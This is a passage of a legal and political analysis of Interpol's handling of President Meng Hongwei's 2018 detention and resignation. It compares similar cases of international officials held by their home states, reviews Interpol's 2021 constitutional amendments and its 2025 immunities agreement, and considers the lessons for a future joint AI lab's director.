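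In late December 1985 the Romanian ambassador telephoned Bota to say that the foreign ministry wanted him in Bucharest for a day or two of consultations about President Nicolae Ceaușescu's disarmament initiative. Bota went, noticed that people were following him, then learned that he could not leave. He dates the start of his detention to 27 December, whereas the Christian Science Monitor's *UN diplomat missing for six months*, published in June 1986, reported that he left Geneva on Christmas Day. When his wife tried to telephone him, the foreign ministry eventually told her that he had resigned and would be working there.

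Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, who had succeeded Waldheim, did not accept this. His spokesman told the Monitor that the Secretary-General insisted Bota submit any resignation personally, as the UN's staff rules required. Pérez de Cuéllar appealed twice to Ceaușescu, several governments raised the case in Bucharest, and the UN indicated that it might stop hiring Romanians until Bota returned. Six months after Bota's disappearance, the UN had not filled his post. A counsellor at Romania's mission to the UN repeated that Bota had resigned and added that publicity would not help.

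Unlike Interpol, the UN also had evidence from telephone calls. Bota's friends at the UN had reached him by phone and reported that he was keen to return to Geneva and that the promised job at the foreign ministry had never materialized. These conversations made the government's story hard to believe. But Pérez de Cuéllar's demand did not depend on them, because a rule requiring an official to appear in person works even when nobody has heard from him.

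Delegates took up the case in New York that autumn. A United Nations index record (1986) lists Bota's name under a speech on 6 November in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Another United Nations record (1986) shows that a speaker raised the case eleven days later in the Fifth Committee, during a debate on the privileges and immunities of UN officials. Bota remembered a whole meeting of the First Committee on his case in 1987.

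According to FUMN's biography, *Ambassador Liviu-Aurelian Bota*, he remained in Romania until February 1988, twenty months after the Monitor's report. UNIDIR lists him as director only until 1987, which means that he lost the directorship before he got out, even though his resignation had been refused. He kept his standing as a UN official whom his government was holding against his will. After his release he returned to Geneva, and he later led UN observer missions in Tajikistan and Georgia. By his account, about ten years after the debates, a Romanian representative told the First Committee that his detention had been politically motivated. The pressure may have contributed to his release, but it is impossible to tell how much from his case alone.

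In both Bota's case and Meng's, a government held an official after he returned home and then reported that he had given up his international post. But Bota was on the UN's staff, and his job did not depend on Romania's continued approval, so he was still the director if his resignation was invalid. China could make the validity of Meng's resignation irrelevant by withdrawing him as a delegate. A joint AI lab would probably employ its director, as the UN employed Bota. It could then refuse a resignation that arrived through the director's home state, unless its founders had also made the job conditional on a national post.

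### The amendments of 2021

Interpol began to review its rules soon after Meng's departure. On 22 October 2018, fifteen days after he resigned, the Executive Committee held an extraordinary session and discussed the need to strengthen the organization's governance. It discussed this again just before the Dubai assembly, which set up a working group to review the legal provisions on Interpol's governing bodies. The assembly's resolution (Interpol, 2018) cited older commitments, including a 2016 recommendation to modernize the organization's basic texts, and did not mention Meng. Given the timing, his case probably made the review urgent, but some reform was already on the agenda.

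The working group eventually included representatives of 40 countries, under Khoo Boon Hui, a former president of Interpol. Its proposals went to the General Assembly in Istanbul in November 2021. The Assembly approved Interpol's *Amendments to Articles 15, 17, 19, 23 and 24* (2021) by 135 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions, and they took effect when the session closed. Constitutional amendments needed the votes of two-thirds of all 195 members, or 130, so these passed with five votes to spare.

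Three of the amended articles bear on a case like Meng's:

| Article | In force in 2018 | Since November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Thirteen members from different countries, with no express duty to keep a national post | Members must hold a national post throughout their term |
| 23 | A member who ceases to be a delegate may not remain in office | The term ends when the national post ends, and the member's government notifies Interpol |
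| 24 | Members serve until the end of the Assembly session in the year their term expires | The General Assembly can end a member's term early |

Under the new versions of Articles 15 and 23, whether a president can stay in office depends on whether he or she still holds a national post. This is clearer than the old test, which depended on whether the president was still a delegate between two meetings of the Assembly. The change gives some protection against a government that wants to remove its member quietly, because it must now end the person's national post instead of just dropping a name from a list. That may be difficult in a country where a police chief can challenge a dismissal in court.

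Under the 2021 text, China could have ended Meng's presidency without his resignation by removing him from the ministry in October 2018 and notifying Interpol. It may in fact have waited until the following March to remove him, but a state that can hold a vice minister for months without a lawyer can also dismiss him on the first day. Meng was also nearing retirement, so his government could have ended his presidency before 2020 by retiring him on schedule. Under the old rule, it could have chosen to keep a retired policeman in its delegation.

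Article 24 filled a different gap. In 2018 the constitution had a procedure for Interpol to remove its Secretary General but none for it to remove a president, so a president's own government could remove him even though the Assembly that elected him could not. The details of the new procedure are in Interpol's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Committee* (1994), which the Assembly amended at the same session. In exceptional circumstances the committee may propose, by a two-thirds majority in a secret ballot, that the Assembly end a member's term. The member concerned may not vote, so eight members must agree if all twelve others vote. The rules give two main examples of sufficient grounds: conduct that seriously damages Interpol's reputation, and a serious breach of a member's obligations under Article 15 or 23.

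The second of these grounds strengthens the tie to the home state, because it would cover a member who tried to stay on after losing his national post. Interpol could therefore remove a president for refusing to leave after his government had dismissed him for defying it. The reputation ground is more useful, because it lets the Assembly act against a member whose own government wants to keep him. Neither ground helps a member who has done nothing wrong and whose government has detained him.

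Interpol did not present the reform as an answer to that problem. Khoo promised "more transparency, clarity, stability, continuity and integrity" in the committee's work (Interpol, 2021), and Stock spoke of trust, reputation and clear ethical rules. The same package required candidates to apply at least 45 days before the Assembly and required the committee to adopt a code of conduct. These are sensible measures against badly chosen or badly behaved members. There is also a reasonable case for the national-post rule, because Interpol is an association of police authorities and a member who has left the police can no longer represent one.

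Under the amendments, a government can no longer count on keeping its member in office against the Assembly's wishes. But its power to remove a member, which is the power that mattered in Meng's case, is now more explicit than it was in 2018. A member who loses their national post also loses their Interpol office, and no one at Interpol is required to hear from them.

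## What Interpol did, and what it could have done

### The first three days

According to the South China Morning Post, Jürgen Stock said at his press conference in Lyon on 8 November 2018 that Interpol had first learned of its president's disappearance from media reports on 5 October. By then Meng had been silent for ten days. The first week of October is a public holiday in China, which may be why nobody at headquarters had worried. Still, Article 26 of Interpol's constitution requires the General Secretariat to maintain, as far as possible, "direct and constant contact" with the president.

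At first Interpol distanced itself from the case. Its *Media statement concerning Mr Meng Hongwei* (2018), published on 5 October, called his "alleged disappearance" a matter for the French and Chinese authorities, pointed out that Stock ran the organization from day to day, and said Interpol would not comment further. But the next day Interpol (2018) released a two-sentence statement in which Stock said it had asked China "through official law enforcement channels" to clarify Meng's status, and that he looked forward to an official response that would address "concerns over the President's well-being".

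According to Stock, China answered by sending a high-level delegation to the Lyon headquarters on Sunday 7 October, and the delegation reported that Meng had written a letter of resignation and was no longer a delegate of China. China's Interpol office sent the letter later that day, and Interpol announced the resignation that night. The announcement mentioned neither the visit nor China's decision to withdraw Meng as a delegate.

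The visit leaves little doubt that China had withdrawn Meng, at least by word of mouth. If the delegation flew in from China, it must have left before Grace Meng spoke to reporters that Sunday, so her press conference cannot have prompted the resignation, though it may have hastened the announcement of the investigation. But the officials may equally have come from the Chinese embassy in Paris. Either way, officials who claimed to know Meng's wishes were in the same building as the Interpol staff who needed to confirm them.

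### Six weeks without an elected president

Interpol's work continued because Stock, not Meng, managed it. Stock told reporters that police around the world were querying Interpol's databases 200 times a second. Those queries did not depend on the president. Only the General Assembly and the Executive Committee needed someone to chair them, and Kim Jong-yang took over that role at once. The committee met on 22 October, and the Assembly opened in Dubai on 18 November as planned, with about 1,000 officials from 180 countries.

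Interpol kept functioning without Meng, which was good for police work but also made it easy for Interpol to say little. If it had stopped functioning, Stock would have had to press China for an answer within days. Instead he called the situation "very regrettable" and said day-to-day operations had to continue. Nobody had proposed stopping them, so the remark makes sense only if he thought pressing China harder would put them at risk.

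In Dubai the members chose between Kim and Alexander Prokopchuk, a Russian general and Interpol vice-president. According to RNZ's *Russia loses Interpol presidency vote to South Korea* (2018), critics accused Prokopchuk of using red notices against opponents of President Vladimir Putin while heading Interpol's Moscow bureau, though nobody had made such accusations about his time as vice-president. The British foreign office and the US secretary of state backed Kim. A group of US senators compared Prokopchuk to a fox in charge of a henhouse, and Lithuania and Ukraine threatened to leave Interpol if he won.

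Kim won on 21 November. Interpol did not publish the vote count, and press reports differ. RNZ reported 101 votes to 61, and The National's *South Korean Kim Jong-yang elected as Interpol president* reported 98 to 64. Both counts total 162 votes, so Kim fell short of the 108 needed for the two-thirds majority that Article 16 requires in the first two ballots. He therefore probably won in a later round, where a simple majority is enough, and the two counts may come from different rounds. Russia complained of "unprecedented pressure and interference". Stock replied that the election had been free and transparent, according to Reuters' *Interpol elects South Korean as president, Russia condemns Western pressure*.

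The campaign, like the objections to Meng's election two years earlier, was about what a government might do through the presidency. How the post became vacant received much less attention. Interpol announced that Kim had won and would complete the term of Meng, "who resigned in October 2018".

### Whether the rules required silence

Stock told reporters that Interpol's rules forbade him to investigate what had happened to Meng. "We are not an investigative body," he said, adding that Interpol's role was "not to govern over member states". Press reports do not specify which rule he meant, but two articles of Interpol's constitution support him. Article 26 lists the General Secretariat's tasks, which do not include investigating crimes or detentions, and Article 3 bans political activity. Sending a team to Beijing to question investigators about the arrest of a vice minister would have gone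 beyond Article 26 and probably breached Article 3.

However, Article 3 doesn't prevent Interpol from looking at the politics of a prosecution. Interpol has to do so whenever someone claims that a red notice is political. It did so in the dispute that led to *El Omari v. The International Criminal Police Organization*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided in 2022. A court in the United Arab Emirates had tried Oussama El Omari in his absence and convicted him of embezzlement. He asked Interpol to remove or change a notice about him because he considered the conviction political. Interpol considered his request and refused it on the ground that he had not shown that the political elements of the case outweighed the criminal ones. If this kind of assessment were itself a political activity, Interpol could not enforce Article 3 at all.

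Stock could have answered that in such cases Interpol is deciding what to keep in its own files, whereas Meng's detention was China's affair. That is a fair distinction, but it also makes the resignation Interpol's business, because it ended the term of Interpol's own president. Stock needed to know whether the resignation letter really came from Meng and expressed his own decision, not whether Meng had taken bribes. When reporters asked what assurance Interpol had of this, Stock replied only that he had no reason to suspect anything wrong.

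Human Rights Watch made a more modest demand, suggesting that Interpol's leaders try "a mere expression of concern" about their missing colleague. It said no rule forbade this. The best evidence that it was right is Stock's statement of 6 October, which mentioned concerns about Meng's well-being. If Article 3 allowed that statement, it would have allowed a second one a month later. Article 2 also gives a mild reason to make one, since it commits Interpol to work in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

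The same statement makes the group's charge of "unconcern" slightly unfair, because Interpol did voice concern for one day, while Meng was still its president. After the letter arrived, Stock said he was "strongly encouraging" China to provide details and expected it to do so "when the right moment comes". Meng's safety was no more certain on 8 November than on 6 October, but Interpol no longer had to count him as its president.

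### The options open in October 2018

The simplest step was to ask to speak with Meng. Stock could have asked the Chinese delegation on 7 October, or Kim could have done so as acting president, and neither needed anyone's permission. A refusal would not have harmed Interpol and would have been a reason to doubt the resignation letter. The greater danger was that China would agree and put Meng on the telephone with a guard beside him. He might then have confirmed the resignation under the same pressure that had perhaps produced it, making it harder for Interpol to express doubts later. An in-person meeting with a diplomat from another country present would have reduced that risk, though China would have been less likely to allow it.

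Stock may have asked for something like this in private, since he said he was in "constant" contact with the Interpol bureau in Beijing. But the bureau was a poor channel for such a request, because Meng had once led it and it belonged to a police force whose ministry had already said he had only himself to blame.

Interpol could also have withheld recognition of the resignation. No one there had the power to reject it, but Interpol could choose how to describe it publicly. Stock could have announced that China no longer considered Meng its delegate, that his term had therefore ended, and that Interpol had been unable to confirm with him that he wished to resign. All of this would have been accurate on Stock's own account of 7 October, and Kim would still have taken the chair. The announcement would have caused some anger in Beijing, which would have had to answer publicly for removing an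 elected international official. Going further and treating Meng as president until he appeared in person, as the United Nations had treated Liviu Bota, would have achieved little, because China's withdrawal of him as delegate ended his term whether or not the resignation letter was genuine.

A more formal option was an extraordinary session of the General Assembly. Under Article 10 of the constitution, the Executive Committee or a majority of the members (97 of 192 at the time) could have requested one. The committee could have done so on its own when it met on 22 October, but the ordinary session was due to open less than four weeks later, so members would have paid for a second trip to gain very little time. An extraordinary session would cost less today because Interpol's General Regulations now allow it to take place online. In 2018 it made more sense to raise the matter at the ordinary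 session in Dubai, where the Assembly could have set up a special committee on the case under Article 11.

Governments were able to organize in that time. About a hundred countries voted for Kim, roughly the number that could have called an extraordinary session. But Interpol elects its presidents by secret ballot, so voting against Prokopchuk carried little risk. A country that signed a request to discuss Meng would have openly offended China on behalf of a man who might well be guilty and whose replacement was already in office.

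Stock, Kim, the committee, the Assembly and each member government could have protested publicly. Huang argued in a 2018 opinion piece, *Why Interpol must keep up the pressure*, that China's announcement of the detention raised more questions than it answered and that Interpol must not let the matter rest. The case against protest is that Interpol depends on its members' willingness to share information and has few ways to put pressure on them. Its constitution has no procedure for suspending or expelling a country. China could have responded to a protest by sharing less information or ignoring other countries' requests, and police elsewhere would have suffered some of the consequences.

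It is hard to know how real that danger was. China wanted Interpol's help in bringing back fugitives, so it had its own reasons to avoid a long quarrel. Russia's behaviour after Dubai is also some evidence that the danger was limited. Several governments had campaigned openly against its candidate, Prokopchuk, and two had threatened to withdraw from Interpol if he won, yet Moscow announced that he would stay on as vice-president and work to strengthen Interpol's position. But Russia's quarrel was mostly with other governments, and a protest by Stock might have provoked more lasting resentment in China.

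Probably none of these measures would have freed Meng. But Interpol would have lost very little by asking to see him and describing his departure accurately, and its critics are more persuasive on this point. The case for a special session or a sustained public protest is weaker, because Interpol had more to lose and probably little to gain.

### Jackie Selebi

Interpol had lost a president to a corruption case once before, under much the same constitution. Jackie Selebi became South Africa's national police commissioner in 2000, an Interpol vice-president in 2002 and its president in 2004, according to Sowetan's *Timeline to justice* (2010). When the press began to report allegations against him, Interpol (2006) called him "a man of the highest professionalism and integrity" and said it would be "very unfortunate" if anyone believed unsubstantiated rumours over his word. The following year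 Selebi admitted that he was friends with Glenn Agliotti, a drug trafficker, and in September 2007 South African prosecutors obtained a warrant for his arrest.

On Friday 11 January 2008, the High Court in Pretoria rejected Selebi's attempt to stop his prosecution. Prosecutors announced that they would charge him. They alleged that he had ignored Agliotti's drug dealing and taken $170,000 from him, according to JURIST's *INTERPOL president resigns amid South Africa corruption charges* (2008). On Saturday President Thabo Mbeki placed Selebi on extended leave, as Business Recorder's *South African police chief resigns as Interpol president* (2008) reported. On Sunday Selebi, who denied any wrongdoing, resigned from Interpol in a short letter, writing that he did not want the allegations to damage the organization's reputation. Interpol made the letter public, according to The Independent's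 *Police chief quits over charges*.

That Saturday, Interpol (2008) said that it was monitoring the case and that the Executive Committee would discuss it in February. It considered commenting on the investigation inappropriate, but praised Selebi's work. When it announced Selebi's resignation on Sunday, Interpol (2008) quoted Stock's predecessor, Ronald Noble, who also praised Selebi. Noble said that such allegations called for a thorough prosecution and that the proper way was to bring charges "promptly before a court of law and not through media leaks and speculation".

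South Africa was responsible for most of the openness in Selebi's case. He was a free man who could deny the allegations, hire lawyers and challenge the prosecutors in a public hearing. Anyone who doubted his resignation could ask him about it, so Interpol had no need to verify his resignation letter. Meng, however, was in secret custody, where neither reporters nor a lawyer could reach him.

But Interpol also behaved differently in 2008, when it published its president's letter and its Secretary General, Noble, publicly told a member country's prosecutors how they ought to proceed. His remark intervened in a national case as much as anything Human Rights Watch asked of Stock would have. Stock could have repeated it almost word for word, since China had not yet charged Meng in court, and it would have suited Meng's situation better than it had Selebi's.

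A kinder explanation for the difference is that Interpol had learned to be careful. A South African court found Selebi guilty of corruption, and in 2011 he began a 15-year sentence, according to Polity's *Jackie Selebi dies* (2015). The glowing 2006 statement must have been embarrassing after that, which is a good reason not to vouch for a president's honesty. But Stock could have asked where Meng was and whether he had a lawyer without taking a view on the bribes.

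Interpol first sought to separate itself from the accusations against both men. In 2008 it stressed that the allegations against Selebi had nothing to do with his work as president, and Stock told reporters the same about Meng, according to Hong Kong Free Press. Both resignation announcements ended with nearly the same sentence about helping police to secure borders and protect citizens. This approach did Selebi little harm because he could speak for himself.

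### Grace Meng's arbitration

Grace Meng next tried to hold Interpol legally responsible. Ordinary courts offered her little, because international organizations usually have immunity from lawsuits. In El Omari's case, American judges held that Interpol had the same immunity in the United States as a foreign government. Interpol's 2008 headquarters agreement with France offers arbitration instead. Article 24 sends disputes between Interpol and a private party to a tribunal under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, whose Secretary General appoints the arbitrators.

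Representatives of Meng and his wife, Grace Meng, submitted a claim against Interpol in April 2019, according to Euronews' *Wife of former head of Interpol sues the international police agency*. She made it public after her husband pleaded guilty that June. In a press release, she said that Interpol had "failed to protect and assist my family" and was complicit in wrongful acts by China. On 5 October 2018, Interpol had called the disappearance a matter for France and China. She wanted a tribunal to decide whether this was right or whether Interpol had breached its obligations to her family, according to the South China Morning Post's *Grace Meng, wife of fallen Interpol head Meng Hongwei*. One of her lawyers, Rutsel Martha, was a former general counsel of Interpol.

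Interpol called the claims legally baseless and otherwise declined to discuss them because the proceedings were confidential. Grace Meng then said that Interpol had threatened her for speaking out. Interpol called this a "complete mischaracterisation" and said it had only reminded her and her lawyers of their duty to keep the proceedings confidential. Both may well be describing the same letter. Interpol's lawyers would have seen it as routine, but her main complaint was that nobody would tell her anything, so she would have read it as a threat. Confidentiality is common in arbitration, but here it also meant that Interpol did not have to explain publicly what had happened at its headquarters on 7 October.

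A 2016 amendment to Article 24, which Stock himself had signed for Interpol, was a serious obstacle to the claim. In it, France and Interpol agreed to exclude disputes "whose origins lie in the application or interpretation of the Organization's Constitution", according to the Journal officiel de la République française's *Decree No. 2016-326 of 17 March 2016* (2016). They wrote it mainly with disputes over police data and staff employment in mind, but the wording is broader.

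The amendment probably excludes an argument that Interpol should not have treated Meng's resignation as valid, because that argument would depend on the constitution's rules about the Executive Committee. The complaint that Interpol abandoned his family in Lyon has a better chance of falling within Article 24, but his wife would then have to show that a duty to protect them comes from a source other than the constitution. Complicity is even harder to prove. It normally requires knowingly helping with the wrongful act, and China had detained Meng before Interpol heard that he was missing. At most, Interpol helped China afterwards by announcing the resignation without questioning it.

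The South China Morning Post and Euronews covered the arbitration soon after it began, so neither could report an outcome. If the proceedings are confidential, as Interpol maintained, they may have ended without an announcement. Grace Meng was still asking in December 2026 for an inquiry into how Interpol had handled the case, so the arbitration apparently did not give her an answer she could use in public.

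### Hong Kong, December 2026

Interpol opened its 94th General Assembly in Hong Kong on 30 November 2026 (Interpol, 2026). The choice of a Chinese city was controversial. In his opening speech, John Lee, the city's leader, presented Hong Kong as a "super-connector" for international security and promoted the "proactive disruption" of crime through Interpol. In *Hong Kong becomes China's security "super-connector"*, Tatlow and Feng (2026) called such ideas deeply threatening to dissidents, Uyghurs, Tibetans and others who had fled China.

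On 1 December, the second day of the meeting, Grace Meng emailed letters to Interpol's president, Lucas Philippe, and to members of the Executive Committee, and shared them with AP. She wanted Interpol to press Beijing for evidence that her husband, who had turned 73 the week before, was alive, and for news of his condition and where he was being held. She also called for an outside inquiry into Interpol's handling of the case. She wrote that Interpol had accepted China's announcement of the resignation "without verifying whether that letter was signed under duress". She told Philippe that his election and his long career in the French police had given her hope, but that the choice of Hong Kong sent "a deeply troubling message" to people whom governments pursue across borders.

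The Assembly closed on 3 December. LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026), a press release, lists resolutions approved by delegates from some 160 countries on catching fugitives, on child victims of crime, and on cybercrime and terrorism that use AI. It lists nothing about Meng. Philippe called the meeting "a new beginning". Interpol did not respond to AP's request for comment on the letters.

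Only Beijing can meet her request for proof that Meng is alive. Interpol can do no more than ask, as it could in 2018, and asking may be harder now that Wang Yong of China is a vice-president on the Executive Committee. But Interpol could hold the inquiry she wants without China's help. The resignation letter should be in its own files in Lyon, along with any notes of the 7 October meeting, and Stock and his colleagues could say whether anyone asked to speak to Meng. Stock has since left office, so his successor, Valdecy Urquiza, would not be investigating his own decisions.

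## Whether immunity protects an international official from his own government

Interpol treated Meng's detention as China's affair. If he had been immune from arrest in China, detaining him would also have broken a promise to Interpol, and Stock could have protested on legal grounds without commenting on Chinese politics.

### Functional immunity, personal immunity and waiver

Functional immunity protects an official from legal process only for acts done in an official capacity. It lasts for life, so a retired official remains immune for what he signed in office. Personal immunity protects an official from arrest or detention, whatever the accusation, but it ends with the job, mission or journey it covers.

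Both exist for the organization's benefit, so the organization can waive them. A waiver is an express decision, by the body entitled to make it, that an immunity will not apply in a given case. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, the model for many later treaties, requires the Secretary-General to waive an official's immunity if, in his opinion, it would impede the course of justice and the UN can give it up without harming its interests.

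Treaties often don't protect a person from his own state, for reasons that come from diplomacy. An ambassador needs protection from the country that receives him, but his own government sent him, can recall him and may prosecute him when he gets home. The same is true of national delegates to international meetings, and the 1946 Convention gives them no protection against the governments they represent. Governments also dislike putting some of their citizens beyond the reach of their own police, because if the home state cannot prosecute an official, there may be nobody else who can or will.

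This reasoning is weaker for people who work for the organization. They are not supposed to be their government's agents, and that government usually has more power over them than any other, since it controls their passports and can often reach their relatives. If their immunity does not apply in their home state, they lack protection where they most need it. The 1946 Convention partly reflects this by giving UN staff functional immunity with no exception for nationals.

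### What covered Meng in 2018

Article 15 of Interpol's headquarters agreement with France applied to Meng as president. It gives members of the Executive Committee immunity from arrest and detention while they carry out their functions on French territory and while they travel to or from a meeting. This immunity lapses in the case of a crime or if the police catch them committing an offence. Members also have functional immunity, which continues after their term. The Secretary General has broader immunity because Article 16 gives him the status of the head of a diplomatic mission.

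None of this could bind China, because a treaty binds only its parties, and the only parties to this one are France and Interpol. Even the words about journeys commit only the French authorities, for instance if the president lands in Paris on the way to a meeting in Lyon.

Article 20 does not require France to give its own nationals immunity from arrest, though France must acknowledge the international nature of a committee member's functions and may not interfere with them. Interpol's current president, Lucas Philippe, is French, so France owes him less protection from arrest in Lyon than it owed Meng.

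China could have promised immunity in its own agreement with Interpol. Until 2025, Interpol relied on bilateral agreements negotiated case by case, according to its *Privileges and Immunities*. The UK government (2023) concluded one. Katzenberg and Kuthiala (2026), two of Interpol's lawyers, write in *Innovations in Multilateralism* that officials had consistent protection only in the host state and elsewhere depended on "ad hoc assurances or diplomatic goodwill". There is no sign that China had a standing agreement with Interpol in 2018.

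China probably made a temporary immunity agreement with Interpol for the General Assembly in Beijing in September 2017. Interpol had required an agreement on immunities before it would hold the September 2005 Assembly in Germany, according to a paper put to the Bundesrat (2005), the upper house of Germany's parliament. For the 2023 Assembly in Vienna, Austria gave diplomatic privileges to Executive Committee members and the relatives accompanying them, according to the Bundeskanzleramt, the Austrian chancellery. If China made a similar agreement, Meng may have been immune from arrest during the Beijing session. But the agreement could have excluded Chinese citizens, and it would have expired long before he was detained in September 2018.

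Functional immunity would not have protected Meng from the bribery charges, even if China had granted it. It covers what an official does for the organization, and the court convicted Meng of taking money for favours he did in his Chinese posts, some of which he held long before Interpol elected him. He would have had a stronger claim to immunity if the bribe had been for tampering with a red notice. Even then, it would be hard to call taking the money an official act, and Interpol would have had good reason to waive any immunity that applied.

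This limit works well as long as prosecutors are honest. But the home state chooses the charge, and a government that wants to punish an official for his international work can accuse him of tax fraud, or of something he did ten years earlier. Functional immunity would not protect him from such charges, but personal immunity would, because it applies whatever the accusation. For the same reason, it also protects an official who really did take bribes.

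### Dumitru Mazilu and Param Cumaraswamy

The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, has twice considered whether someone working for the UN has immunity against his own state. The first case involved Romania, which was also holding Liviu Bota when the case began. Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, was a member of a UN human rights sub-commission. In 1985 the sub-commission asked him to write a report on human rights and youth. He did not appear at its Geneva session in August 1987, and Romania's mission reported that he had had a heart attack.

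Mazilu gave the UN a different account in his letters, writing that the authorities had refused him permission to travel and had put strong pressure on him and his family. He added that a foreign ministry commission had asked him early in 1988 to give up the report voluntarily, and that he had refused. As in Bota's case, the government wanted his departure to look like his own choice.

In 1989 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the Court whether Section 22 of the 1946 Convention applied to Mazilu. That section gives "experts on missions" for the UN the protection they need to work independently, including immunity from arrest. Romania argued that Mazilu was not such an expert, and that even an expert had no immunity in the country where he lived, only in the countries he visited for the UN and on the way there.

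On 15 December 1989 the Court unanimously held that Section 22 applied to him. It found that an expert could be on a mission without travelling and rely on the Convention against his own state. It reasoned that the Convention expressly denies delegates protection from their own governments but has no such rule for experts, so experts have that protection unless their state has made a valid reservation.

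The opinion came too late to test whether Romania would obey it, because Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell a week later. Until then the government had kept Mazilu in the country, and his report reached the sub-commission only because he found other ways to send it out. Romania had also made a reservation to the clause under which states accept the Court's opinion as decisive in a dispute with the UN, so the opinion was only advisory. The Court had answered only whether the Convention applied, not whether Romania had broken it.

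The second case involved defamation suits in Malaysia. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, became the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers in 1994. The following year a legal magazine published an interview in which he discussed lawsuits in the Malaysian courts. He then faced four suits at home for a total of about $112 million.

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan found that Cumaraswamy had spoken in his official capacity and was therefore immune. Malaysia's foreign minister filed a certificate that left the question to the judge and did not pass on Annan's finding. The High Court let the first suit proceed.

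On 29 April 1999 the International Court of Justice held, by fourteen votes to one, that Cumaraswamy was immune for what he had said in the interview. It also held that Malaysia should have told its courts about Annan's finding, and that those courts should have decided the question of immunity first. National courts must presume such a finding is correct, the Court added, and may set it aside only for the most compelling reasons. The presumption matters because functional immunity gives an official little protection if his home state's courts can decide for themselves which acts were official.

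Malaysia complied, but slowly. In October 1999 a court registrar in Kuala Lumpur still refused to strike out a suit. In July 2000, more than three years after the first suit began, a High Court judge accepted the international ruling and dismissed one of the cases. Cumaraswamy was free throughout, had lawyers, and could show a judge the UN's documents. A detainee in liuzhi has no lawyer and no judge to show such documents to.

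Neither ruling covered Meng, because Interpol is not part of the UN and the 1946 Convention does not extend to its officials. China joined that convention in 1979 and, like Romania, made a reservation to the clause on the International Court of Justice. So a Chinese UN official would have immunity in China for his official acts, but the UN could not obtain a binding ruling if China disagreed.

### Aydın Sefa Akay

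Aydın Sefa Akay's case is closer to Meng's, because his own government arrested him on a charge that had nothing to do with his international work. Akay, a former Turkish ambassador, was a judge of the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, the UN court completing the work of the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Its judges do much of their work from home, and Akay was in Turkey working on an appeal-level case about the Rwandan genocide when police arrested him in September 2016. Prosecutors accused him of belonging to the movement that Turkey blamed for the attempted coup two months earlier.

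The UN asserted Akay's immunity and asked for his release. In January 2017 the Mechanism's president, Theodor Meron, ordered Turkey to free him and stop the prosecution. Turkey did neither, and Meron reported it to the Security Council, without result. In June 2017 a court in Ankara sentenced Akay to seven and a half years in prison for membership of a terrorist organization but released him pending appeal. He went back to work on the case from Turkey. A year later UN Secretary-General António Guterres reappointed the Mechanism's other judges but not Akay.

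The European Court of Human Rights ruled in Akay's favour on 23 April 2024. The Turkish courts had reasoned that he had only functional immunity, which could not cover membership of a terrorist organization. But the Mechanism's statute gives its judges diplomatic immunity while they are working for it, and the European Court held that this protected Akay from arrest even when he was working remotely in his own country. His detention had therefore violated his right to liberty, and the search of his home had violated his right to respect for his private life and home.

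Turkey had defied the UN and the Mechanism when obeying them would have freed Akay. The European judgment came seven and a half years after his arrest. It awarded him damages but could not restore his seat on the court. It is still the best authority for the view that personal immunity can bind an official's home state, but it is of limited use to someone in Meng's position because it rested on a statute that the Security Council had adopted, and no comparable human rights court has jurisdiction over China.

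### The General Agreement of 2025

Interpol now has a general treaty on immunity. Twelve experts from foreign ministries, three from each of Interpol's regions, drafted the final text between February and April 2025. China did not supply any of them. The General Assembly adopted the agreement in Marrakesh that November by 117 votes to 2, with 26 abstentions, according to the resolution (Interpol, 2025).

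The text, printed in Tractatenblad's *Algemene Overeenkomst betreffende de privileges en immuniteiten van de Internationale Politie Organisatie* (2025), the Dutch treaty series, treats four groups of people differently:

| Person | Immunity from arrest | Protection against the home state | Who may waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Committee member, including the president (Article 9) | During official activities and on journeys to and from meetings | No exception for nationals | The text names nobody |
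| National delegate (Article 10) | During official activities and on journeys to and from meetings | None | The delegate's government |
| Secretary General (Article 11) | Throughout the term, as for the head of a diplomatic mission | Functional immunity only | General Assembly |
| Other staff (Article 11) | None beyond functional immunity | Functional immunity only | Secretary General |

Article 9, the most important for a future president, grants committee members immunity from arrest "within and with respect to the States Parties". Article 10(2) removes a delegate's protection against his own state, and Article 11(7) lets states limit their own nationals on the staff to functional immunity. Article 9 contains neither limit. The International Court of Justice relied on the same contrast when it concluded that Mazilu had protection against Romania, so a tribunal would have good grounds to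 read Article 9 the same way.

A home state could make some arguments against immunity. A committee member usually has a senior post in his national police and may attend the Assembly as part of his country's delegation. His government could say that he was travelling as a delegate and that Article 10(2) therefore applied. It could also cite the preamble, which reaffirms that states do not intervene in one another's domestic affairs. These arguments are weaker than the plain wording of Article 9, but they might be enough for a government looking for an excuse.

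If their home country has joined the agreement, a part-time president is immune from arrest there during Interpol business, while the full-time Secretary General is immune there only for his official acts. A joint AI lab that copied this text would give its director the weaker protection. However, Article 13 requires states to take reasonable measures for the safety and free movement of Interpol's staff, with no exception for nationals. The Secretary General could rely on that, though it is vaguer than a ban on arrest.

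Article 14 specifies who can waive immunity for every group except committee members. A home state cannot waive a president's immunity by treating him as its representative, unless he really was travelling as one. Since the agreement grants immunities in Interpol's interest, the natural reading is that Interpol decides, but the agreement does not specify which body decides for it. The Assembly is the best candidate because it elects the president and can remove him. But it normally meets only once a year, and a government that wants a quick decision might press the Secretary General to make it instead. The 1946 Convention uses the words "in his opinion" to leave the judgment on waiver to the UN Secretary-General. The agreement omits those words, so a government could argue that the facts, and not Interpol's view of them, determine when Interpol must waive immunity.

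A state could remove the protection altogether through a reservation. Article 21 allows any reservation that is compatible with the agreement's object and purpose, if the state makes it when it joins. China could therefore join and exclude its own nationals from Article 9. Interpol would find it hard to object, since the agreement lets states deny protection to their own delegates and deny most protection to their own nationals on the staff.

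So far few countries have joined in any form. The Dutch Treaty Database's *General Agreement on the privileges and immunities* lists eleven that signed in Marrakesh on the last day of the Assembly: Austria, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana, Lebanon, Libya, Mali, Mauritania, Nicaragua, Palau and Serbia. Bromund and Grossman report in *Why Interpol’s Member Nations Should Reject Its New Privileges and Immunities Agreement* that Andorra and Spain signed later. Neither China nor France is on the list.

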